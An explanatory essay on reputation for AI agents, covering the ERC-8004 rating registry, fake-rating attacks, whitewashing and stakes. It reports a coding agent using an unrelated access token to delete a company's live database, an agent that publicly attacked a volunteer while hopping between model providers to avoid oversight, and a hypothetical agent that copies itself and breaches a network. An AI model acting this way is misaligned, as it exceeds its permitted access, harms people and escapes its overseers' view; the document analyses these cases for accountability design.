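# Reputation for AI agents: should trust attach to the instance, the model or the developer?

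## What a reputation does, and the parts of an AI agent that could carry one

A reputation is a shared belief about how someone will act, based on a record of how they acted before. Buyers rely on reputations when they cannot inspect what they are paying for, and sellers protect theirs because a bad one loses them future business. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with tools, such as running commands, browsing websites, sending messages and spending money. It is built around a language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. People give agents work that they would once have given to an employee or a contractor, and they want to know beforehand which agents do it well. Unlike a contractor, an agent is made of parts from several firms, and a record of good or bad work could attach to any of those parts.

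### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine job in a test copy of the system, it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an access token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. A single command deleted the volume in nine seconds,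 along with the backups stored on it. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab listed several kinds of token with narrower permissions, but conceded that the set-up process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

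Public accounts of the deletion attach it to three names, Claude, Cursor and Railway, none of which identifies the running program that sent the command. Crane called it a failure of Cursor and of Railway, listed earlier accidents with Cursor, and left the question of the model's responsibility to a later post. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* led with the model. The summary in the OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), names Claude and Cursor but not Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page files the same event under Railway's programming interface.

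### The parts

That running program was an *instance*, one running copy of an agent with its own task, memory and account or identifier. At PocketOS it was a single Cursor session. How it behaved depended on its *configuration*, which covers the model, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. Cursor's maker wrote part of this configuration, and PocketOS wrote another part, including project rules against destructive commands. The stray token was also part of the configuration.

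Claude Opus 4.6 is a *model version*, one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to any input). Claude is a *model family*, a line of versions under one brand. The *developer* is the company that trains the model, here Anthropic. The *operator* is the person or firm that configures an agent and puts it to work, here PocketOS, though Cursor's maker had already done much of the configuring. Railway fits none of these terms, but it ran the service on which the agent acted and could have stopped the damage.

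An agent can also keep its account name while the model behind it changes, and perhaps its instructions too. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library, and published an attack on the volunteer who turned it down. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, written by that volunteer, reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent had switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything it was doing. Its character came from a plain-English file of instructions that included advice not to back down. The agent had permission to rewrite this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had been added. The volunteer put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that an operator had ordered or approved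 the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

Even the number of agents can be unclear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and consults other companies' models along the way. Months later, it turns out that something in the group broke into a defence contractor's network. One could count the original and its copies as one agent, since they began identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. They argue that penalising the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm.

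How much we can learn about one level from a record at another depends on how many products share the same parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a public survey of agent products, documents 30 prominent products as of December 31, 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Ten of the thirty products listed on the survey's website (AI Agent Index, 2025) belong to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so most of the rest run on a model from another company. Nine of the thirty let the customer choose among models from different providers, so the product's name is not enough to identify the model in use. The survey does not measure how much people use each product, and it excludes tools that only write code, such as Cursor.

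Products that share a model can still differ. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses assemble from templates, as a joint product in which HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model. Yet most of the published evidence is about the model. Of the 30 agents studied, only four had their own system card (a developer's report on testing and safety), and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23.

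### Prediction and discipline

People want a reputation to do two jobs, prediction and discipline. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls the goal of prediction trust calibration, which means that whoever hands over a task should trust the other party as far as its real abilities warrant. Discipline means giving someone a reason to behave well because a bad record will hurt them. A record can help with prediction without providing discipline, just as a town's flood records help predict the river without affecting it.

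Discipline matters where there is *moral hazard*, the temptation to take less care when others cannot see it. Before the accident, PocketOS could not see that Railway's interface for programs lacked the undo period that its dashboard had. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* isolates this temptation in theory by assuming that everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities. Buyers then have nothing to learn about who is competent, so the rating system's only purpose is to make sellers exert effort as often as possible.

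*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the basic condition for a seller to keep a promise that no court enforces. The price must exceed the costs the seller could save or recover by enough that the future profits lost by cheating, discounted to today, are greater than the gain from cheating. A seller that earns no more than it could elsewhere loses nothing when customers leave. Carl Shapiro's 1983 paper on quality premiums adds that, in a competitive market, the extra profit repays the seller for the lean early period when it was building its reputation.

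The arithmetic is short. Suppose that honest work brings a profit of 1 in each period, and that the seller values a profit one period away at 0.95 of the same profit today. This 0.95 is the discount factor. Call the value of staying honest for ever V. It consists of today's 1 plus the same endless stream starting one period later, so

V = 1 + 0.95 V, and therefore V = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

A seller who cheats earns some amount G today instead of the honest 1 and, if the loss of reputation is permanent, earns nothing afterwards. Cheating is profitable only if G is more than 20, because the seller gives up 19 in future profit as well as today's honest 1.

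The threshold for G is 20 only if customers always find out about misconduct, blame the right party and never come back. If only a fraction p of misconduct reaches the culprit's record, the expected loss falls from 19 to 19p, and the threshold becomes 1 + 19p.

| What happens after misconduct | Largest one-time take deterred |
|---|---|
| The culprit always loses all future business | 20 |
| Half of all misconduct reaches the culprit's record | 10.5 |
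| One case in ten reaches the culprit's record | 2.9 |
| The culprit always loses business, but customers return after ten periods | 8.6 |
| The culprit has no future business to lose | 1 |

The last row describes an instance that someone starts for one task and then shuts down, as well as a party that can drop its name and start again without penalty. The third row describes the danger when an agent has many parts and each supplier can blame another.

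Things other than reputation also keep quality up. According to its summary, *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends the argument to sellers with no repeat business, who may still maintain high quality if some customers can recognise it before buying or if the law punishes fraud at least some of the time.

Nobody, including the session, gained from the PocketOS deletion itself, so there was no temptation for a bad record to outweigh. The relevant gain for the theory is the money and effort that firms save by taking less care, and these firms are the parties with future income at risk. Railway left a deletion without an undo period, Cursor's maker relied on written instructions to hold back destructive commands, and PocketOS left a powerful token on disk.

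### How far a clean record predicts

The first difficulty in using a reputation for prediction is sample size. Suppose an operator's agent has completed 200 tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the tasks are independent, the chance of 200 successes in a row is (1 − f)²⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 1.5% here. (Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation.) The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in 67 tasks, so it gives little assurance about an agent that can delete a database.

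If the pooled records of everyone who uses the same model version show no failures in 300,000 tasks, the upper bound drops to about 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000. Pooling also helps detect flaws that all copies share. If the model fails once in 10,000 tasks wherever it runs, a single operator with 200 tasks has only a 2% chance of seeing a failure, while the pooled records should contain about thirty.

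But the pooled bound applies to the average failure rate, and one operator's rate can be much higher. Suppose the 300,000 tasks come from 1,500 operators with 200 tasks each, and one operator has a configuration that fails on average once in every 100 tasks, perhaps because it leaves a powerful token where the agent can use it. If the others never fail, the average failure rate across the pool is about 0.0007%, which is still under the bound. The bad configuration has a 13% chance of completing its 200 tasks without a failure, in which case the pool contains no failures. A customer of that operator who relied on the pooled bound would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand. The pool also has no data on configurations that operators set up later.

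An individual agent's record is therefore usually too short, while the model's pooled record is longer but partly about other people's agents. The pooled record is the better guide if failures come mainly from the model's weights, but even a very long one may be misleading if they come mainly from tools, permissions and instructions.

Each kind of record can be judged by whether it predicts the next act and whether the loss of reputation reaches someone who can prevent a repeat. At PocketOS, a mark against the finished session would do little on either count. A mark against Claude Opus 4.6 would warn other users about a model that guessed when it should have checked, though many of them would have no such token within an agent's reach. Blame also fell on Railway, which was able to act and within days had changed how deletions work for all its customers. One case cannot show how much of that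 change came from concern for its reputation and how much was ordinary repair. When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported the recovery, the outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in it. In the matplotlib case, the volunteer asked GitHub, which hosts the code, to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account has stopped acting, and the operator who could have restrained the agent remains anonymous.

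## Rating each agent separately: the ERC-8004 public registry

The most direct way to give AI agents a reputation is to keep a separate public record for each one. A record like this, for a single agent or firm, is an *individual reputation*. It needs a name that follows the agent from job to job and a place where strangers can leave and read ratings. The agent in the matplotlib case had a name and a history, but only on GitHub. ERC-8004, a technical standard titled "Trustless Agents", provides a register that no single company runs. Its records are public, so outsiders can check how reliable the ratings are.

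### How the registry works

ERC-8004 runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can erase it afterwards. People use a blockchain through addresses, which work like account numbers, and one person can create as many as they like. Each ERC-8004 registry is a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that accepts or rejects new entries by fixed rules.

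*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries: one for agents' identities, one for their ratings and one for independent checks of their work. The first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which address owns it. The number points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where it offers services. Nobody checks that the agent exists. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an early text of the standard, states that the registry cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

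The record therefore belongs to an account. The owner can run several copies of the agent under one number, or replace the software. An AI developer complained in the public *ERC-8004* discussion thread that the language model is not part of the identity, even though agents can behave very differently on different models. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a documented copy of the contracts, suggests listing the model and its version in an optional file attached to each rating.

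To rate an agent, a client sends the reputation registry the agent's number, a value, the number of decimal places in that value and, optionally, two short tags describing what it measures. For example, 9977 with two decimal places means 99.77. The value can be negative, and it can represent a score out of 100, a response time in milliseconds or revenue in dollars. The client can also link to a file with details of the task or proof of payment. Any address may rate any agent, except the agent's owner and those the owner has authorised to manage it. Clients can mark a rating as withdrawn but can't delete it, and anyone may attach a reply.

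Two ratings of agent 14645 from January 30, 2026, show how little a record may contain. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) displays a value of 84, empty tags and a comment that the agent's feedback was helpful. The other rating, also on QuickNode, has a value of 80 and the comment "This is it. This is the one." Neither mentions a task or a payment.

In early drafts, a client could rate an agent only with the agent's authorisation, which the agent gave when it accepted a task. One participant in the *ERC-8004* thread wanted to drop this rule because it discouraged feedback without stopping fake clients. Someone who owns both the agent and its supposed clients can sign every authorisation. The rule also gave agents some control over who could criticise them. The deployed version has no such rule. According to ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, the January 2026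 revision also replaced a simple whole-number score with the open-ended value.

The validation registry is meant for more important work. The agent's owner names a validator and gives it a job's inputs and outputs, and the validator returns a verdict between 0 and 100. The validator might rerun the job after putting up a *stake* (a deposit it loses if misconduct is proven), check a mathematical proof that the stated computation took place, or rely on tamper-resistant hardware. Chain.Love says this part of the standard is still being revised.

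The standard leaves payments, overall scores and the detection of fake raters to outside services.

### What people registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to May 13, 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. No validation registry was running yet on any of these blockchains, so the paper studies only the identity and reputation registries.

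| Xiong and colleagues' findings | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
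| Ratings written by flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Roughly 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Many of the others had no file (53% on Ethereum and 37% on Base). On BNB Smart Chain most agents had a valid file, but owners had copied much of the text. One description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 registrations, nearly all on that chain.

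Ownership looks very concentrated on Ethereum, where 1% of the owning addresses hold 58.5% of the agents. Some of these addresses belong to platforms that register agents for others. On Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. A large holder therefore may not run all the agents it has registered.

Later counts are higher but harder to interpret. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. In early December, ASPERN's tracking site *Where anyone was rated* counted 2,361,344 ERC-8004 registrations, compared with 941,317 in an earlier count on its *Overview* page. The site does not explain the jump, so the total is best treated as provisional. Its other figures are consistent with the May findings. On December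 2, only 369 of the 2,520 host computers it contacted responded successfully.

### Why the average fails

Buyers would like a single number for an agent, but the registry met none of the four conditions Xiong and colleagues set for trusting one. The ratings must measure the same thing, a few raters must not be able to swing the result, each rating must reflect a real transaction, and cheating must cost more than it brings in.

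The most basic problem is that ratings use different units. On Base, the 732 ratings tagged "revenues" average about 1,640, while all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" are zero. Filtering by tag doesn't always help, because raters can use different scales under the same tag. The middle half of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" ranges from 4 to 86, apparently because some raters scored out of five and others out of a hundred.

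Even with consistent units, a plain average would fail because the contract accepts values as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Together they add up to about 155,045. One more rating of −155,045 brings the total to zero, and with it the average. To move an average of n ratings from m to any target t, an attacker needs one rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

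The required value grows with the number of honest ratings, but so slowly compared with the limit that the trick would keep working until an agent had at least 10³⁶ of them.

Restricting values to the range from 0 to 100 would rule out that attack but leave a slower one. To lift an average of n ratings from m to t, an attacker would need n(t − m)/(100 − t) ratings of 100, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. Using only ratings on a 0–100 scale, the researchers found that the median agent on each chain needed just one, and that between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

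Lowering an agent's score is also cheap. Bringing the most-rated agent's average below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, which would cost 46 cents at Base's median fee. The median rating is harder to move than the average, because an attacker must write about as many ratings as the honest raters did. For this agent, that means about 1,550 ratings, which would cost a little over $4.

The ratings also come with almost no evidence that the rater used the agent. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of them have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The researchers then looked for unmentioned payments by raters. Agents often pay each other through x402, a system for small automatic payments over the web, but only 6.2% of raters on Base had sent anyone the kind of payment x402 uses. The rest, who wrote 94.9% of the ratings, cannot have used x402 to pay the agents they rated, though some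 may have used a free service or paid by other means.

On Base, the agents whose income the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Their actual income may be higher, because the researchers dropped any payment they could not assign to a single agent. On these numbers, manipulating ratings is cheap, but so far there has been little money to gain from it.

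### Who wrote the ratings

In a *Sybil attack*, someone uses many identities to create fake ratings. The registry's only defence is the rule against owners rating their own agents, and an owner can evade it by opening a new address.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such addresses by tracing how raters were funded. A new address usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. The researchers traced each rater to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged raters who shared a source. If one address had funded raters on two chains, they joined those raters into one group.

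Addresses with the same source of funds may not be under the same control, because people who buy currency at one exchange and withdraw it to new addresses may all have that exchange as their first funder. The researchers excluded funders that are smart contracts, but they describe no step for excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets and give no error rate. They call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. The 90.6% for Base is the share of raters with a common source of funds, and the share who are fake could be well below that.

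The payment records also leave doubt about whether the method flagged the right ratings. On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Yet the researchers matched 669 of these proofs to real payments. Some raters may have copied someone else's payment reference or paid an agent of their own. Others may have been real customers whom the method flagged by mistake.

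The flagged raters' behavior is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These made up about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and nearly three quarters of them had the value 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the addresses were never active again. The funding test alone would have missed this group because a contract supplied the money, so the method can err in both directions.

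Automated ratings are not necessarily self-promotion. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings, and by 15.9 points for agents that offered a service, which a buyer might choose. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Many ratings on Base have tags such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty", which would fit automatic scoring services working through a list. About 41% of the rated agents there had no registration file, so it is hard to see how a client could have found and hired them through the registry.

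Removing the flagged ratings leaves 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents with none. Unless the method is wrong about most of the people it flags, few agents on BNB Smart Chain or Base have a record from independent clients. Ethereum looks better, with 84% of rated agents keeping at least one rating. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have higher adjusted reputations, although activity doesn't show that an agent does good work.

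Even if every rating were honest, the records would be too short to predict much. A rated agent on Base has about four ratings. By the calculation in the previous section, four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. In ASPERN's December count, 92% of rated agents had only one rater, and a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If the scores reflected a lasting quality of the agent, each agent's two scores should agree to some extent. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could not compare ratings with later performance, because agents do their work outside the blockchain.

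### Why counting raters cannot be made safe

John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, named the attack in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having similar computing power and proving it at the same moment.

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied rules that turn a network of ratings into scores. They called a rule symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. A plain average over all raters is symmetric. They proved that no symmetric rule can resist Sybils, except trivial ones that don't use the ratings.

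In the proof, an attacker creates a fake counterpart for every participant in the network and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants do. One fake then has the same position as the best-rated real participant. A rule based only on the pattern of ratings must give both the same score, so the attacker now owns a top-rated identity.

Rules that measure trust from one participant's point of view can avoid this result. If a buyer counts only trust passed along from people it already relies on, a copied network with no links to those people gets none.

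After sending their findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and incorporating the response, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the specification never offered the raw average as a trust signal. A caller who asks the contract for a summary must specify whose ratings to include, and the specification leaves it to outside services to work out which raters deserve trust. Requiring callers to choose raters is the right kind of rule in Cheng and Friedman's terms, because a buyer who names ten trusted raters is unaffected by ten thousand fake ones.

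Those ten are hard to find. Xiong and colleagues report that the expected services for judging raters do not yet exist. With about four ratings per agent, a buyer's trusted raters will seldom have used the agent in question. The buyer can get the full list of an agent's raters from the registry, but including all of them produces the plain average again.

### Repairs and rival designs

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes for each of these weaknesses. A standard test would distinguish working agents from reserved names, which would be hidden from search. A list of approved tags would set the unit and range for each tag and set aside one tag for an overall score. Summaries would use a median or a trimmed average (which drops the extremes) and limit how much any one rater can contribute. One rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

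They also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would make fake ratings more expensive, though perhaps not by much, since someone who pays their own agent gets the money back, minus the transaction fee and the payment service's cut. If the service kept 10%, faking a hundred $1 jobs would cost about $10. The researchers therefore add that influencing a score should become more expensive as more money depends on it, for example by requiring raters to put up a stake that they lose if a dispute goes against them.

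Their last proposal is to limit influence by source of funds, so that a thousand addresses with one funder would count as one rater. This has the same weakness as their detection method. Honest customers of the same exchange could share a single vote, and an attacker who knew the rule could fund each address by a different route. The researchers have not built or tested any of these changes, and they suggest trying them against attackers who adapt.

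*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to the registry, combines an agent's ratings from several blockchains and discounts short records. An agent with one rating has its score halved, and the discount disappears only at 1,024 ratings. Submitting that many costs less than $3 at Base's median fee, so the discount deters cheating only if something else screens the raters.

AgentBond's builders explained in the *ERC-8004* thread that an agent deposits its own money before accepting work, and the client receives the deposit if the agent fails. In a dispute, two of three reviewers decide. The agent's score depends on completed jobs, disputes and forfeited deposits, which the builders say cannot be faked. But an owner who also acts as the client can complete any number of jobs, so a good score shows only that somebody paid the fees. The deposit is more useful to a client, who can claim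 it if the agent fails, whether or not the agent's history is real. AgentBond was running on a test network when its builders described it.

AgentReputation, a decentralised framework that Chishti, Oyinloye and Li proposed in 2026, belongs to a line of research that ties feedback to its context. According to Xiong and colleagues, this research holds that a rating is meaningful only if its users know what it was for and have reason to believe the rater. On that view, praise for an agent's translation should count for little when the job is trading.

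AgentValve, the design by Zhang and colleagues, takes the approach that Cheng and Friedman left open. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with, and there is no public score. A payment can go ahead only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough capacity. The payment uses up that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback restores it, while a complaint removes it permanently.

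Suppose two links, each worth $10, lead from honest agents to a fraudster. The fraudster can create thousands of identities and have them trust each other with any sum, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of those two links. Honest buyers can therefore have at most $20 at risk at one time, and each complaint reduces that amount.

A fraudster could also pose as a buyer and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To reach them, the fraudster must first earn trust by paying honest sellers and leaving good feedback. The system limits how many links a payment may cross. If the limit is four, each dollar the fraudster pays to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars' worth of trust between honest agents.

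Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the predicted limit even with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is a lot for agents on Base that had received a median of 70 cents in total.

AgentValve also relies on a set of founding agents, called TrustRoots, that are assumed to be honest and extend the first links. A new seller pays a fee to get a link from one of them. A market meant to need nobody's permission thus depends on a few parties to vouch for newcomers, much as Douceur's result would suggest. The limit protects buyers from large losses, but a seller's place in the network is only weak evidence of how well it will do the next job.

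## When an agent can drop a bad name and start again

Nobody can erase a rating from ERC-8004, but the owner of a badly rated agent can abandon its number and, for a small fee, register the same software again with an empty record. This is called *whitewashing*. It limits what any individual reputation can do, because the worst penalty for a bad record is having to start over.

### Why newcomers pay

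Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied the problem in early online communities. In one of their examples, a woman joined an internet support group with an invented story about an eating disorder. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banned her, she joined another.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what a name has done before, but any player can take a new name for free.

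If players couldn't change names, they could keep each other honest by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous period. When players can change names freely, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The threat then works only if newcomers fare worse than players with good records. Since nobody can tell real newcomers from returning cheats, both have to be treated worse. In the arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them with some probability q.

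To find q, compare what an established player gains and loses by cheating another one. The gain is 1 today. The loss comes next period, if the player is still around (probability 1 − α) and has to return as a newcomer. Whenever dues are payable, the player then loses 2 on meeting an established player, by earning −1 instead of 1. On meeting another newcomer the player loses 1, by missing the chance to collect dues. The expected loss matches the gain when

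q(1 − α)(2 − α) = 1.

If players stay for ten periods on average, the share who leave each period, α, is 0.1, and established players must cheat newcomers 58% of the time. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. If players stay for four periods on average, the average payoff falls by 14%. Once more than about 38% of players leave each period, cheating every newcomer is not enough to keep established players honest with each other. Instances that are each started for a single task have turnover far above that threshold.

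Trusting newcomers unless someone cheated in the previous period would be kinder than imposing dues, which make every newcomer accept worse terms at first. But in a large market someone cheats or makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would rarely be trusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but never absent, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues. In practice the dues are milder. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and newcomers among people trading game cards by post had to send their card first.

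Whitewashing also makes a new name more likely to belong to a bad seller. Suppose that 100 good and 100 bad sellers enter a market each period, and that 10 of the good and 50 of the bad fail a customer in their first period. If those 60 take new names when the next 200 sellers arrive, only 110 of the 260 new names belong to good sellers, or 42% instead of 50%. In *Reputation and Communication*'s model of online selling, a seller who can get a new identity does so once its reputation falls below a new seller's, so buyers seldom see the worst records.

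In the earlier example of a seller with a profit of 1 per period and a discount factor of 0.95, the permanent loss of its name deterred any one-time take of up to 20. If the seller can return under a fresh identity worth 10, it keeps 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 in discounted future profit after cheating, and the largest take that reputation deters falls to 10.5. To deter a take of 15, buyers would have to treat all new names, including those of honest newcomers, so badly that a new name was worth no more than about 5.3.

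Shunning newcomers would hurt most sellers on ERC-8004. About 80% of the agents that Xiong and colleagues counted there had no ratings, so buyers would have few left to hire.

A fee for each new name could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor players out. Friedman and Resnick imagine a case where losing a dollar matters one hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. If players stay ten periods on average, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player expects to earn only 10 in total, so they would never join. A deposit that players forfeit after misconduct costs honest players less, but someone has to decide who misbehaved.

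Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers." An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person in each market. It uses a cryptographic signature that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it has signed. People keep their privacy but cannot come back under a second certified name. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to a person or company, because anyone can copy software.

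### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

In Friedman and Resnick's game, an agent gains 1 from cheating whatever its reputation. But customers entrust more money to an agent with a good name, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect. The model's main quantities are below, with some symbols simplified and illustrative values added.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
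|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation level: how good the ratings are, from 0 to 1 | |
| M | Maturity: how much evidence supports them, from 0 to 1 | |
| v | Volume: money entrusted to the agent per period, which rises with F and M | up to $1,000 |
| f | Fee earned by honest work, as a share of volume | 0.05 |
| θ | Share of the volume that the agent could steal | 0.5 |
| R | Cost of restarting after a theft | $100 |
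| k | Stake forfeited after a theft, as a share of volume | to be found |
| a | Cost per period of tying up each dollar of stake | 0.02 |

Level (F) and maturity (M) reinforce each other. In the simulations, an agent's volume as a share of the maximum is the square root of F × M. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 attracts 30% of the maximum volume, and one with 0.9 on both attracts 90%.

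Each period the agent either works honestly or steals and restarts. Without a stake, stealing brings θv − R and honest work brings fv minus the cost of any effort. With the example's numbers, stealing brings more that period once the volume exceeds $222. Each extra dollar of volume adds 50 cents to what the agent can steal and 5 cents to its fee. If the agent stays honest, that dollar also brings another 5 cents in every later period, so a better reputation raises both the value of keeping the name and the gain from stealing.

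This gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' objection that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer entrusts to an agent. If the agent's customers together never had more than $222 at risk, the agent would gain nothing in the short run by stealing, even without a stake.

### How large a stake?

With a stake, a thief gets (θ − k)v − R. An honest agent gets (f − ak)v, because tying up the stake costs akv. Leaving effort aside, honesty pays at least as well at the maximum volume if

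k ≥ (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a).

In the example, the stake is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98, or about 36% of volume. At a volume of $1,000, a thief would take $500, forfeit the $357 stake and spend $100 on restarting, which leaves $43. An honest agent would earn a $50 fee and pay $7 to tie up the stake, which also leaves $43.

The formula assumes that the thief wants to come back and that every theft costs it the stake. A thief who leaves for good doesn't pay to restart, so deterring one would take a stake of 46%. If only half of thefts were detected, and undetected thieves kept both their stake and their name, the required stake would be 83%. Somebody must also hold the money and decide when to take it.

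In another respect, 36% may be far too high, because the comparison covers only one period and ignores what the agent would earn later under its good name.

### When future earnings count

Gatta and colleagues include those earnings in the full version of the model. The results are clearest when reputations change very slowly, so that an agent with a good name keeps it and one that restarts stays near the bottom. If there is no stake, an extra dollar of volume is worth θ to a thief, who gains it only once, and f/(1 − β) to an honest agent, where β is the discount factor. A better reputation therefore strengthens the incentive to be honest if f/(1 − β) is larger than θ, and the temptation to steal if it is smaller.

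At a discount factor of 0.95, the example agent's future fees are worth $50/0.05 = $1,000, twice the $500 it could steal, so it needs no stake. If the agent also has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each period, the effective discount factor falls to 0.855 and the fees are worth only $345, less than it could steal. Short product lives may therefore affect an agent's honesty as much as the cost of a new name does.

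Whether stealing pays also depends on how quickly the agent can recover. Suppose a restarted agent earns nothing for a while and then regains its full volume. At a discount factor of 0.95, with no risk of obsolescence, stealing pays if the recovery takes nine periods or fewer. In the model, a new name has to earn its maturity through real business. On ERC-8004, where a thousand ratings cost a few dollars, a thief could fake a long record almost at once, though this would help only if buyers believed the ratings.

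The simulations use a stealable share of 0.7, a fee of 0.06 and a restart cost of 5% of the maximum volume. In one set, reputations change slowly and the discount factor is 0.9. Gatta and colleagues' formula implies that, without a stake, agents with less than about 45% of the maximum volume stay honest and those with more steal. A stake of about 8% would keep them all honest, whereas the one-period formula would give 61%. As reputations change faster, the simulated boundary between honest agents and thieves moves away from the formula's prediction, and temptation no longer rises steadily with reputation.

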